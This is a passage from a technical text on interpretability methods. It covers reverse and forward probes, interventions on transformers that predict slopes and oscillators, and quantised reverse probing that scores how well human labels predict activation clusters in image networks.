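The team then intervened using the reverse probe from w and w², which often explained much of a layer's variance. They tried to set w to 0.5 in every sequence and calculated the slope implied by the output, ŷ/x. If the intervention worked, this slope would be 0.5 whatever the true slope was.

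| Result | Models |
|---|---|
| Success | 4 |
| Partial success, linear | 3 |
| Partial success, nonlinear | 2 |
| Failure | 16 |

In models with a quadratic encoding, the implied slopes included both 0.5 and −0.5. This is expected if the layer stores w², because the reverse probe then predicts the same activations for both slopes.

The four successes are strong evidence that those models use w. The 16 failures are harder to interpret. Some of the smaller models probably don't use w, since no probe could find it. But a model that does use w could also fail the test, for example if it has another copy of w.

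The third and fourth criteria also gave different results. According to the companion paper, w explained the same share of variance in two four-layer models, one with 2 units per layer and one with 8, but the intervention worked much better in one model than in the other.

### Three ways to predict an oscillator

A weight on a spring is a simple harmonic oscillator. Its motion follows the equation

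ẍ + 2γẋ + ω₀²x = 0,

where x is the distance from the resting position, ẋ is the velocity and ẍ is the acceleration. The natural frequency ω₀ determines how fast the weight oscillates, and the damping γ determines how quickly the motion dies away. If v is the velocity and z is the pair (x, v), the equation becomes

dz/dt = Az, with A = [0, 1; −ω₀², −2γ],

where the semicolon separates the two rows of the matrix.

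The main experiments had no damping (γ = 0). The transformer received the position and velocity at regular intervals of Δt and had to predict the next pair. ω₀ and Δt were constant within a sequence but varied between sequences, and neither appeared in the input. Kantamneni and colleagues generated 5,000 sequences of 65 steps, with Δt anywhere from zero to a full period of oscillation. They trained the same 25 sizes of transformer as before. The transformers learned to predict the motion accurately, even at frequencies outside the training range.

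The team considered three methods. Each multiplies recent points by a matrix that depends on ω₀ and Δt. The method's intermediate variable is this matrix or a power of it.

The linear multistep method uses the rates of change at several recent points. One common two-step version is

zₙ₊₁ = zₙ + AΔt(1.5zₙ − 0.5zₙ₋₁),

and the intermediate is AΔt.

The Taylor expansion uses only the latest point, but includes higher powers of AΔt:

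zₙ₊₁ = zₙ + AΔt zₙ + (AΔt)²zₙ/2 + (AΔt)³zₙ/6 + …

The team used (AΔt)³ as its intermediate, to distinguish it from the multistep method.

The matrix exponential is the sum of the infinite Taylor series, written zₙ₊₁ = e^{AΔt}zₙ. Without damping,

e^{AΔt} = [cos ω₀Δt, (sin ω₀Δt)/ω₀; −ω₀ sin ω₀Δt, cos ω₀Δt].

Suppose ω₀ = 1 and the weight is at x = 1 with v = 0. For Δt = 0.5, the Taylor expansion up to the third power gives x = 1 − 0.5²/2 = 0.875 and v = −0.5 + 0.5³/6 = −0.479. The table compares the three methods for a short step and a long one.

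| Method | (x, v) after Δt = 0.5 | (x, v) after Δt = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear multistep, two steps | (0.880, −0.531) | (0.79, −5.98) |
| Taylor expansion, third power | (0.875, −0.479) | (−3.50, 1.50) |
| Matrix exponential (exact) | (0.878, −0.479) | (−0.99, −0.14) |

All three methods are reasonably accurate for the short step, but the two approximations are too inaccurate to be useful for the long one. A step of 3 is just under half a period, and more than half of the training sequences had longer steps relative to their period. So even before probing, there was reason to expect the transformers to use the matrix exponential.

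All three intermediates contain the same information, because anyone who knows one can work out ω₀ and Δt, and therefore the other two intermediates. Linear probes can distinguish them only because the conversions between them are nonlinear, and a powerful nonlinear probe could recover all three equally well.

### Results without damping

The table shows how the three intermediates did on each criterion. The values for the first and third criteria are the highest among the 25 models.

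| Criterion | AΔt | (AΔt)³ | e^{AΔt} |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Forward R² | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| 2. Correlation between encoding and performance | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| 3. Reverse R² | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| 4. Models better than guessing after replacement | 11 of 25 | 11 of 25 | 18 of 25 |

For the fourth criterion, Kantamneni and colleagues replaced a layer's activations with the reverse probe's prediction from each intermediate and let the model finish its calculation. They compared the results with guessing, defined as always predicting the mean of the dataset. This baseline is easy to beat, and 11 models beat it even with AΔt or (AΔt)³. The size of the errors is more informative, and the errors were about ten times smaller with the matrix exponential.

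In a second test, the researchers multiplied Δt by a random factor, recalculated the intermediate and the activations, and checked whether the model's predictions matched the new Δt. They ran this test on the model where the matrix exponential had its best reverse fit and on the model where the other two methods had their best reverse fits. The matrix exponential worked best in both models. Changing ω₀ gave similar results.

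Comparing reverse scores gives the matrix exponential a slight advantage, because it has three different entries that vary between sequences, while AΔt and (AΔt)³ have two each. The extra predictor raises the highest possible score and allows a closer replacement. The forward scores don't have this bias, and they also support the matrix exponential.

### Testing whether the other scores are by-products

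Kantamneni and colleagues suspected that the forward scores of 0.66 and 0.67 for the other two methods were by-products of storing the matrix exponential, rather than signs that the models also use those methods. To check, they generated synthetic activations from e^{AΔt} alone and probed them for all three intermediates. The forward and reverse scores for AΔt and (AΔt)³ were close to those from the real models.

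A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose that ω₀ is always 1, Δt is spread evenly between 0 and 2π, and a layer has two units with activations cos Δt and sin Δt. The layer stores the matrix exponential and nothing else. The variance of Δt is 3.29, the variance of sin Δt is 0.5 and their covariance is −1, so the squared correlation is

1/(3.29 × 0.5) = 0.61.

The other unit, cos Δt, is uncorrelated with Δt, so a forward probe for AΔt has an R² of 0.61. The reverse probe explains 61% of the variance of one unit and none of the variance of the other, so its R² is 0.30. For (AΔt)³, the forward and reverse R² are 0.60 and 0.30. A forward R² of about 0.6 is therefore no evidence that a layer stores AΔt or (AΔt)³ separately.

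This check is useful when candidate variables are correlated, because it shows what scores to expect if the network stores only one of them. Here, the matrix exponential is enough to produce the other scores. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that the check can't rule out that a model also uses another method. Even in the best case, the matrix exponential left 22% of the layer's variance unexplained.

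The team's list also omits an exact method that works for steps of any size:

zₙ₊₁ = 2cos(ω₀Δt)zₙ − zₙ₋₁.

The recurrence's intermediate, cos ω₀Δt, is an entry of e^{AΔt}, so a model that used the recurrence would partly meet the criteria for the matrix exponential. Duthé, Evangelou and colleagues (2025), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems*, tested whether a single attention head could learn such recurrences for a lightly damped oscillator. It succeeded only when the two coefficients had the same sign, because attention weights can't be negative. Adding a second head removed this limit. The models in the oscillator study had only one head, but their residual connections can give the latest point a separate coefficient, so they could still use the recurrence.

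The forward scores provide some evidence against the recurrence explanation. In the training data, cos ω₀Δt fills two of the matrix's four entries and is uncorrelated with the other two, so a layer that stored only this cosine would have an average forward R² of 0.5 for the matrix. The best model scored 0.84, so it stored more than the recurrence needs. A more direct test would use synthetic activations built from the cosine alone, or intervene on the cosine.

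### The damped oscillator

The evidence was much weaker when the team added damping. They trained new models on underdamped oscillators (γ < ω₀), which swing back and forth with decreasing amplitude. To stop the motion from dying out too early, they used sequences of 32 steps, with Δt at most one-thirteenth of 2π/ω₀.

| Criterion | AΔt | (AΔt)³ | e^{AΔt} |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Forward R² | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.54 |
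| 2. Correlation between encoding and performance | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| 3. Reverse R² | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.16 |

All three intermediates together explained less than a quarter of the variance in any layer. The team reports no intervention scores for this case.

AΔt and e^{AΔt} have similar scores partly because the steps are short. For small Δt, e^{AΔt} is approximately I + AΔt, where I is the identity matrix, so a linear probe can hardly distinguish the two matrices. This doesn't explain why both reverse scores are so low, for which Kantamneni and colleagues offer three possible reasons.

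One is that the models use a method that isn't on the list. Short steps make this more plausible, since many approximate methods are accurate when steps are short. But the missing method is probably not the two-step recurrence. With damping, its coefficients are 2e^{−γΔt}cos ωΔt and −e^{−2γΔt}, where ω² = ω₀² − γ². The first is the sum of two entries of e^{AΔt}, and the second is close to a linear function of an entry of AΔt over this range of steps. If a layer had mainly stored these coefficients, the three intermediates together would have explained most of its variance.

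Another possible reason is that the motion decays towards zero, so later predictions don't require a precise method. In support of this, the forward scores fell as the sequence went on, which did not happen without damping.

The third is that damping gives the models more numbers to encode. The matrix exponential, for example, has four varying entries instead of three. This could lower the forward scores, but it doesn't explain the low reverse scores well, because more predictors should make it easier to explain a layer's variance.

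Models trained only on underdamped motion could still predict overdamped motion (γ > ω₀), in which the weight returns to rest without oscillating. The usual formulas for the two cases look very different, but a numerical method based on the matrix A works for both. Kantamneni and colleagues take this as a sign that the models use some numerical method, although they couldn't identify it with their probes.

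### Later work on physics-trained models

Researchers have since asked similar questions about planetary orbits. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes a transformer that predicted orbits well. But when the researchers trained it further to predict the force on a planet, the predicted forces implied a nonsensical law of gravitation. In *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), Liu, Sanborn and colleagues found that the number of earlier positions available to a transformer affects which variables it encodes.

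| Earlier positions available | Forward R² for force | Forward R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the first transformer calculates forces, as Newton did, and the second fits an ellipse, as Kepler did. This is plausible, because two positions contain much less information about the ellipse than a hundred do. But each transformer also encodes the other's variables with an R² of about 0.9, and the study relied on linear forward probes. Synthetic activations could show whether this R² is a by-product, and interventions could test which variables each transformer uses.

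In *Physics Steering*, Fear, McCabe and colleagues (2025) intervened on Walrus, a much larger transformer trained on many kinds of physical simulation. They subtracted its average activations for smooth flow from those for flow with vortices. Adding the resulting direction to the activations created vortices in smooth flow, and subtracting it removed vortices from turbulent flow. They leave open whether Walrus then simulates a consistent physical process or only makes the output look like a vortex.

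*Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) tested three video-generation models on a rolling ball. Pushing the activations along a probe's direction for rightward motion caused some balls to roll right that would otherwise have rolled left. Pushing the activations along the leftward direction, as a control, never had this effect.

These interventions didn't require the variable to explain most of a layer's variance. Larger models may also spread variables across many dimensions. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) found this for motion in the video models it studied, and warns that a trained model won't necessarily have compact variables for the state of a physical system.

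### Does a used variable explain almost all of some layer?

The third criterion is most plausible for the slope models, which have small layers and a single hidden quantity. An attention layer could specialise in w because the residual connection carried the last x past it. Reverse probes for w and w² can also reach high scores more easily in small layers. In a layer with two units, the ceiling for two predictors is always 1.

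Even in these small models, the evidence for the criterion is mixed. The matrix exponential explained at most 78% of a layer's variance, which is a large share but not almost all of it. When the oscillator was damped, no candidate explained more than 16%, although the models must have used some method.

The criterion also can't hold for every method. The reverse scores of uncorrelated variables add up to at most 1, so two such variables can't each explain almost all of the same layer. A network that uses both could represent them in separate layers, but it may also represent them in the same layer.

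Lampinen and colleagues provide a clear counterexample for a single layer. They trained a network to output a hard fact, but that fact explained only about 5% of the variance in the last layer before the output. To test whether the layer stored steps towards the hard fact in some other form, they took similar networks and gave the reverse probe an indicator for every combination of the relevant input digits, which covers any function of those digits. A large gap between the easy and hard facts remained when the network had learned both together.

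*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the first principal component accounts for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the large language models it studied. A variable unrelated to that component can explain at most 30% of the variance in such a layer, and only 0.1% in the most extreme case.

The high-variance directions alone aren't enough for the network to work, either. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) reports that two of GPT-2's 768 dimensions contain 90% of the variance after the third block, but keeping only the high-variance directions ruined the predictions of the models in that study. The paper describes a direction's importance as its variance multiplied by the output's sensitivity to it, and a reverse probe measures only the variance. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, also concludes that researchers need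 to measure explained variance and effects on behaviour separately.

The other half of the criterion also fails. A variable can explain almost all of a layer without the model using it, because the reverse score doesn't depend on whether any later layer uses the activations.

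## Quantised reverse probes: predicting clusters from labels

A quantised reverse probe predicts which cluster a layer's activation vector belongs to, rather than the vector itself. The researcher sorts the vectors into clusters, replaces each vector with its cluster's number, and measures how well human-readable labels predict that number. Laina, Asano and Vedaldi (2022), in *Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing*, introduced the method to compare image networks, most of which had learned without labels. Researchers had clustered activations before and, according to the survey *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024), usually described the clusters afterwards with labels, keywords or text from a language model. Quantised reverse probing adds a score for how well labels predict the clusters.

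### The problem of combining scores

Laina and colleagues wanted a single number to measure how much of a network's representation people could describe. Forward probes give a separate accuracy for each label, and these accuracies have no natural average because the labels differ in difficulty and number of categories. Separate probes can also miss combinations of labels. For example, a layer might group red apples together without grouping red things or apples in general. Most combinations are too rare to fit a probe for each one.

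A reverse probe uses all the labels at once and gives one score, but its raw squared error depends on the scale of the activations. Reverse R² removes this dependence on scale. It still depends on how the variance is spread over the components, so comparisons between layers need the ceiling. Laina and colleagues used mutual information instead.

### The procedure

The method has five steps:

1. Run the inputs through the network, save one layer's activations, and rescale each unit to mean 0 and variance 1.
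2. Divide the activation vectors into K clusters with the K-means algorithm.
3. Label each input with as many concepts as possible, using 1 for present and 0 for absent.
4. On part of the data, fit a linear classifier that predicts the cluster number from the labels.
5. Calculate the classifier's cross-entropy on the rest of the data and subtract it from the entropy of the cluster numbers.

K-means starts with K centres. It assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its vectors, and repeats these two steps. This never increases the total squared distance between the vectors and their centres, but it can get stuck in a poor solution, so researchers run it several times and keep the best result.

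Laina and colleagues mostly used ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories, with K = 1,000 clusters. They combined the ImageNet categories with 1,343 labels that other programs had assigned, so the probe had about 2.3 million weights. They held out 20% of the images for scoring.

### From cross-entropy to mutual information

Let C be the cluster number and Y the labels. The entropy of C is

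H(C) = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ,

where pₖ is the share of inputs in cluster k. For K equal clusters this is log₂ K, which is 2 bits for four clusters and almost 10 bits for 1,000. The mutual information between the clusters and the labels is

I(C; Y) = H(C) − H(C | Y).

A researcher can calculate H(C) by counting the inputs in each cluster. Counting doesn't work for H(C | Y), because with thousands of labels, few images have exactly the same ones. But as with Pimentel and colleagues' forward probes, the probe's cross-entropy provides an upper limit. If p(C | Y) is the true probability of the cluster given the labels and q(C | Y) is the probe's estimate, the cross-entropy is

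E[−log₂ q(C | Y)] = H(C | Y) + E[log₂ (p(C | Y)/q(C | Y))].

The last term is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and estimated probabilities. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the probe's probabilities are exactly right, so

H(C) − cross-entropy ≤ I(C; Y).

The cluster number is a function of the activations h, so I(C; Y) ≤ I(h; Y) by the data processing inequality. The score is therefore a lower bound on the information the activations contain about the labels. Laina and colleagues wanted to know whether a network groups images in a way that makes sense to people. They did not try to estimate I(h; Y), because no layer can contain more information about the labels than the raw image.

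The bound is exact for averages over all possible inputs, but a finite sample adds some error. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) gives a limit for the cross-entropy. If the loss on a single input never exceeds F, then with probability 1 − δ, the average over N held-out inputs is within

F√(ln(2/δ)/(2N))

of the true value. For F = 10 nats (14.4 bits), N = 256,000 and δ = 0.05, this is 0.027 nats, or about 0.04 bits. The same paper warns that a difference between two estimated entropies is not a strict bound. Here, though, the error in H(C) is tiny, because there are more than 1,000 images per cluster.

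*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines usable information as the target's entropy minus the lowest cross-entropy that a restricted family of predictors can reach. The quantised score estimates this quantity for linear classifiers. Reverse R² is closely related. Xu and colleagues prove that if the predictor is a linear regression with Gaussian errors of fixed size, usable information equals R² multiplied by the target's total variance. Both scores therefore depend on the predictor as well as the layer. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, make the same point about comparing two networks, whose representations may appear different when compared using a rigid predictor but identical when compared using a more flexible one.

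### Normalised and adjusted mutual information

Laina and colleagues report normalised mutual information (NMI), which runs from 0 to 1. They calculate it from the probe's predicted clusters, Ĉ, so it isn't simply the bound above divided by a constant:

NMI = I(C; Ĉ)/mean(H(C), H(Ĉ)).

They don't specify which mean of the entropies they used. *Information Theoretic Measures for Clusterings Comparison* (Vinh, Epps and Bailey, 2009) uses the geometric mean, √(H(C)H(Ĉ)), while scikit-learn uses the arithmetic mean by default. The two means are equal when H(C) = H(Ĉ).

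NMI is above zero even for random guesses. Suppose four inputs form two clusters of two, and someone guesses at random which inputs belong together. The guess is right one time in three and then scores 1 bit. Otherwise it scores 0, so the average is 1/3 of a bit. Vinh and colleagues showed that this inflation grows with the number of clusters and is worst when each cluster has few members. They proposed adjusted mutual information (AMI), which subtracts the chance level:

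AMI = [I(C; Ĉ) − E]/[mean(H(C), H(Ĉ)) − E],

where E is the average mutual information when the predictions are shuffled at random. AMI is 1 for a perfect match and averages 0 for random guesses.

The correction for chance matters even for ImageNet. With 1,000 equal clusters and 256,000 held-out images, random guesses would have an NMI of about 0.22, because the images are spread over a million combinations of cluster and label. Laina and colleagues report an NMI of 0.71 and an AMI of 0.64 for the image network MoCo-v3, which implies a chance level of about 0.20.

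They also report the probe's accuracy, which is only a rough guide to information. With 1,000 clusters, an accuracy of 50% could mean that the labels always narrow the choice to two clusters, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. It could also mean that the labels identify the cluster for half the images and are useless for the rest, which leaves about 5 bits. In *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, Choi, Jung and Watanabe (2023) prove limits on the information that a given accuracy implies, but describe these limits as quite loose.

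### Four clusters: red and blue, squares and circles

Suppose a layer puts red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles into four equal clusters.

| Labels given to the probe | Uncertainty left (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 |
| Shape | 1 | 1 |
| Colour | 1 | 1 |
| Shape and colour | 0 | 2 |

With both labels, a linear classifier can get as close as we like to the full 2 bits of information about the cluster. It can score each cluster as β times the difference between the number of labels that match it and the number that don't. For a red square, the scores are 2β for the correct cluster, 0 for the two clusters that share one label, and −2β for blue circles. If β = 1, the correct cluster gets a probability of 0.78 and the cross-entropy is 0.37 bits. If β = 3, the probability is 0.995 and the cross-entropy is 0.007 bits.

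A probe given only shape can't distinguish red from blue, so it might always predict red. Then H(C) is 2 bits, but H(Ĉ) and I(C; Ĉ) are both 1 bit. NMI is 0.67 with the arithmetic mean and 0.71 with the geometric mean, even though the labels remove only half the uncertainty about C. Dividing I(C; Ĉ) by H(C) alone would give 0.5. *An Empirical Study into Clustering of Unseen Datasets with Self-Supervised Encoders* (2024) similarly normalises AMI by a single entropy, so the score is a share of the uncertainty in the true labels.

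Whether a forward probe can read the colour depends on where the clusters lie. Laina and colleagues illustrate this with an arrangement in which shape is linearly separable but colour is not. The table gives coordinates with the same property.

| Cluster | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|
| Red squares | 1 | 1 |
| Blue squares | 1 | −1 |
| Red circles | −1 | −1 |
| Blue circles | −1 | 1 |

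The first unit gives the shape. Colour depends on the product of the two units, which a linear forward probe can't compute, so it predicts colour no better than chance. A quantised reverse probe still scores 2 bits, because it predicts only which cluster an image is in, and the clusters' positions don't matter. An ordinary linear reverse probe falls in between, with an R² of 0.5, because it explains all of the variance in the first unit and none in the second.

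The quantised score therefore shows that the layer separates red squares from everything else, but not that a later layer could easily read colour separately from shape. Laina and colleagues found similar combinations in real networks. In MoCo-v2, for example, two clusters contained French horns, and labels for people helped to tell them apart.

### Combinations that a linear reverse probe misses

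A linear reverse probe can also fail completely even when the labels determine the cluster. If the layer described above had a third unit that always equalled the second, the direction these two units share would have twice the variance of the first unit, so K-means with K = 2 would divide the images along that direction. One cluster would contain red squares and blue circles, and the other would contain blue squares and red circles.

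Colour and shape together determine the cluster, so the mutual information is 1 bit, but a linear probe finds none of it. Let c be 1 for red and −1 for blue, and let s be 1 for squares and −1 for circles. Then t = cs is 1 for the first cluster and −1 for the second. The probe's log-odds for the first cluster are b + uc + vs, and its loss on an image decreases as t(b + uc + vs) increases. The average of t(b + uc + vs) over the four combinations is zero whatever b, u and v are. Because the loss is a convex function of this quantity, its average can't be lower than its value at zero, which is 1 bit. The best linear probe therefore gives each cluster a probability of one half and scores 0.

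Adding a column for whether colour and shape match would raise the score to 1 bit, but the researcher would have to think of adding it. The 2,343 labels in the ImageNet experiments form about 2.7 million pairs, which is too many to include. Increasing K can also help. With K = 4, the same layer has one cluster per combination of colour and shape, and the linear probe scores the full 2 bits.

### The number of clusters

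The number of clusters, K, limits how much information the score can measure, since H(C) can't exceed log₂ K. Splitting existing clusters can't reduce the mutual information, but k-means chooses new clusters for each K, so a larger K doesn't guarantee an increase. Laina and colleagues nevertheless found that the estimated information rose with K. A larger K also leaves fewer examples per cluster for fitting the probe.

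The normalised scores can change differently as K increases. For the image network DeepCluster-v2, tested on photographs of places, raising K from 500 to 1,000 left NMI at 0.58 but lowered AMI from 0.56 to 0.51 and accuracy from 46% to 40%. The implied chance level rose from about 0.06 to 0.15, so NMI did not show the decline. Scores are therefore comparable only at the same K. In tests on ImageNet with K from 500 to 3,000, the order of the networks stayed mostly the same once K reached 1,000.

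K-means also starts from random centres, but this made little difference. Across five clusterings of the same activations, the standard deviation of NMI was typically below 0.001.

### The distance measure

K-means minimises the squared distances within clusters, which is the same as choosing the K categories with the highest reverse R². It therefore favours directions with high variance. *Solving clustering as ill-posed problem* (2022) describes Ding and He's proof that the principal components, which are the directions of highest variance, would be the best solution if cluster membership could take continuous values instead of only yes or no.

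Rescaling the units doesn't remove this preference, because many units can vary together. Suppose 833 units all equal the same evenly spread quantity, one more unit equals an unrelated variable z that is 1 or −1, and every unit has variance 1. The shared direction then has variance 833. With 20 clusters, K-means splits the data only along that direction, so each cluster contains both values of z in equal numbers and the quantised score for z is 0, even though a forward probe predicts z perfectly. Separating the two values would take roughly 50 clusters.

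Rescaling is still worthwhile when a few individual units dominate. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that one to five dimensions accounted for most of the variation in similarity between activation vectors in language models. Removing one of them often completely changed which tokens looked similar, yet these dimensions did not drive the models' behaviour. The paper recommends standardising the activations before analysing similarity.

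### Label coverage

If a network sorts images by a property that nobody has labelled, the score will be low even if people would recognise the property at once. Laina and colleagues tested how label coverage affects the score by starting with the ImageNet categories and adding one group of labels at a time. The table shows NMI, multiplied by 100, for two versions of MoCo, which learns to match altered copies of the same photograph.

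| Labels | MoCo-v1 | MoCo-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet categories only | 47.70 | 67.69 |
| With objects | 50.43 | 69.20 |
| With scenes | 50.62 | 68.01 |
| With materials | 50.63 | 67.90 |
| With textures and colours | 48.74 | 67.33 |
| With text, sentiment and photographic style | 47.91 | 67.31 |
| With all groups | 55.94 | 71.45 |

Scene and material labels raised MoCo-v1's score slightly more than object labels did, so its clusters depend partly on the surroundings. Two groups of labels lowered MoCo-v3's score. Extra labels can't reduce the true mutual information, so these drops must come from imperfect fitting and chance. Differences of a few tenths of a point therefore mean little.

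Together, the label groups raised MoCo-v3's score by 3.8 points, although their separate effects add up to only 1.3. One explanation is that some clusters depend on combinations of labels from different groups.

### Errors in automatic labels

Labelling a million photographs by hand with every concept would be impractical, so Laina and colleagues used networks trained on other datasets to detect objects, scenes, materials and so on. They argue that the networks' labelling errors are small compared with the looseness of the relation between concepts and clusters, but they found the sentiment labels somewhat unreliable.

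Random labelling errors lower the score. If the colour label in the four-cluster example were wrong for a random 10% of images, colour would provide 0.53 bits instead of 1, and the total would fall from 2 bits to 1.53. Systematic errors can raise the score. If a labelling network marks every snowy picture of a dog as a wolf, and the network under test groups dogs in snow with wolves, the "wolf" label will predict the cluster better than a correct label would. The score measures agreement with the labelling networks, whose labels sometimes differ from those people would give. Hand-labelling a sample of images would show how much they differ.

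### Held-out data

A probe with 2.3 million weights can easily overfit, so the cross-entropy has to be measured on held-out images. Laina and colleagues split the images so that each cluster made up the same proportion of both parts. K-means can still use the held-out images to find the clusters, because it never uses the labels. If the probe overfits badly, its held-out cross-entropy can exceed H(C), which makes the score negative.

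### What quantisation discards

Quantisation removes all variation within clusters. Suppose a layer has one unit equal to the slope w, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1. K-means with K = 4 cuts this range into quarters, and a linear classifier given w as a number can predict the quarter almost perfectly, for a score of nearly 2 bits. A layer that stored only the quarter would get the same score. Reverse R² differs slightly between the two layers, at 1 for the first and 0.94 for the second. An ordinary reverse probe is therefore usually better for a continuous variable such as w.

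Variables in low-variance directions can also disappear from the quantised score. In the layer with 833 matching units, the reverse R² for z is 0.001, which a researcher could still distinguish from zero with enough data, but the quantised score with 20 clusters is exactly zero however much data there is.

The quantised score also does not account for the distances between clusters. Confusing two neighbouring clusters lowers it as much as confusing two distant ones, whereas reverse R² falls more for the second error. This matters most when the activations form a continuous cloud, because K-means returns K clusters even if there are no natural groups. Images close to an arbitrary boundary are then hard to assign from their labels, so the score falls even if the activations vary smoothly with properties that people can name.

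## Comparing models and layers by quantised reverse probing

A quantised score depends on the researcher's choices as well as on the network, so two scores are comparable only if both use the same inputs, labels, number of clusters K, rescaling of the activations and clustering method. Running K-means several times from different starting points shows how large a difference could arise by chance.

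The clustering method is easy to overlook because some networks come with their own clusters. SCAN, for example, is an image network that learns to sort photographs into 1,000 groups. Laina and colleagues found a normalised mutual information (NMI, multiplied by 100 for image networks) of 73.8 using these groups and 69.0 using K-means on the activations. For a similar network, SeLa-v1, K-means gave the higher score, 64.7 against 62.0 for the network's own groups. These differences are as large as most of those between the leading networks.

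### A ranking of image networks

In 2022, Laina and colleagues ranked about 20 methods of training image networks without labels. For each published network, most of which were ResNet-50s, they grouped the vectors of 2,048 activations produced for the ImageNet training photographs into K = 1,000 clusters. They averaged the scores over five clusterings. The table compares some of the ResNet-50 results with linear accuracy, which is the accuracy of a linear forward probe for the ImageNet category and the usual benchmark for such networks. An epoch is one pass through the training images, and AMI is the score corrected for chance.

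| Network | Epochs of training | Linear accuracy (%) | NMI | AMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo-v2 | 200 | 67.70 | 64.76 | 56.05 |
| PCL-v2 | 200 | 67.60 | 68.89 | 62.13 |
| OBoW | 200 | 73.80 | 71.50 | 64.09 |
| DeepCluster-v2 | 400 | 74.32 | 70.85 | 64.01 |
| DeepCluster-v2 | 800 | 75.18 | 69.44 | 62.12 |
| SwAV | 800 | 75.30 | 68.79 | 61.19 |
| DINO | 800 | 75.30 | 68.73 | 61.18 |
| MoCo-v3 | 1,000 | 74.60 | 71.45 | 64.49 |

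Over the full range of networks, the probe predicted clusters more accurately as linear accuracy rose, but this relation disappears among the best networks. For the 11 ResNet-50 entries with a linear accuracy of at least 73%, the correlation between linear accuracy and NMI is about −0.2, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few entries. MoCo-v3 scored 2.7 points higher than DINO despite its lower linear accuracy, and PCL-v2 scored 4.1 points higher than MoCo-v2 at almost the same linear accuracy. Doubling the training of DeepCluster-v2 raised its linear accuracy but lowered its NMI.

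Random variation in the clustering can't explain these gaps, because the five clusterings of each network gave almost the same score. But each row describes a single trained network, and retraining it from a different random start might change the score more than reclustering did. The linear accuracies come from the networks' original papers, which may have fitted their probes differently.

The two measures can disagree because a forward probe can read a category from a low-variance direction, whereas K-means mostly ignores such directions. Several high-scoring methods, including PCL, SeLa and DeepCluster, group images into clusters during training, which may give them an advantage. Laina and colleagues argue against this explanation on the grounds that MoCo-v3 does not use clusters in training, the clustering algorithms differ from the one in the test, and the ranking hardly depends on K.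 These are good reasons to doubt that the test favours one algorithm, but networks whose activations form tight groups could still have an advantage over networks whose activations form a continuous cloud, because fewer of their images lie near an arbitrary cluster boundary.

Vision transformers scored higher than ResNet-50 networks, but with DINO ahead of MoCo-v3.

| Network | Architecture | Linear accuracy (%) | NMI |
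|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo-v3 | Vision transformer | 76.70 | 79.06 |
| DINO | Vision transformer | 78.20 | 81.46 |
| Trained on ImageNet labels | ResNet-50 | – | 83.20 |
| Trained on ImageNet labels | Vision transformer | – | 94.36 |

The ranking of the two methods therefore depends on the architecture, the length of training, or both. Laina and colleagues don't consider the comparison fair, because the MoCo-v3 transformer was trained for 300 epochs and the DINO transformer for 800.

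The scores of the networks trained with labels are less impressive than they look, because the test used the same photographs these networks had learned to sort into the 1,000 ImageNet categories, and the probe received the correct categories as part of its input. A network that had fitted its training data perfectly should score close to 100.

### Do the clusters follow anything besides ImageNet categories?

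If the probe relied only on the ImageNet categories, a high score would mean only that a network groups photographs as ImageNet does. The next table therefore compares probes that received different labels. The first column of scores is for probes that received only the ImageNet categories, and each of the next four columns gives the gain from adding one group of labels. The last column is for probes that received all 1,343 automatic labels but no ImageNet categories.

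| Network | ImageNet categories only | Objects | Scenes | Materials | Textures and colours | Automatic labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo-v2 | 57.39 | +2.43 | +2.09 | +2.03 | +0.43 | 60.14 |
| SwAV | 61.94 | +2.42 | +1.92 | +2.01 | +0.23 | 62.75 |
| SeLa-v2 | 63.29 | +2.23 | +1.69 | +1.69 | +0.03 | 62.88 |
| DeepCluster-v2 | 64.29 | +2.17 | +1.54 | +1.70 | +0.12 | 63.25 |
| OBoW | 64.73 | +2.77 | +1.82 | +2.13 | +0.11 | 64.82 |

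The automatic labels alone predicted the clusters about as well as the ImageNet categories did. When Laina and colleagues used the same labels to predict the ImageNet category, the NMI was 64.2 and the accuracy 46.8%. For OBoW's clusters, the figures were 64.8 and 46.9%. By this measure, people's labels describe the clusters of OBoW, which was trained without labels, as well as they describe the categories people chose for ImageNet.

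However, 691 of the 1,343 labels name objects, and many of these overlap with ImageNet categories. Without the object labels, the remaining labels predicted the ImageNet category much less well. In the table, scenes and materials added nearly as much as objects did, but only because the ImageNet categories had already supplied most of the information about objects.

Some clusters are finer than ImageNet's categories. In one network, two clusters looked very different but both consisted of photographs in the "hockey puck" category. They differed in their labels for people and sports equipment. ImageNet gives each photograph only one label, so a probe using only its categories could not have separated the two clusters.

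So the interpretability score measures more than how closely a model's groups match ImageNet categories, but MoCo-v3's high rank depends heavily on those categories. MoCo-v3 led OBoW by 3.0 points when only the ImageNet categories were used. Adding the other labels raised OBoW's score by 6.8 points and MoCo-v3's by only 3.8, which brought the two level.

### Other collections of photographs

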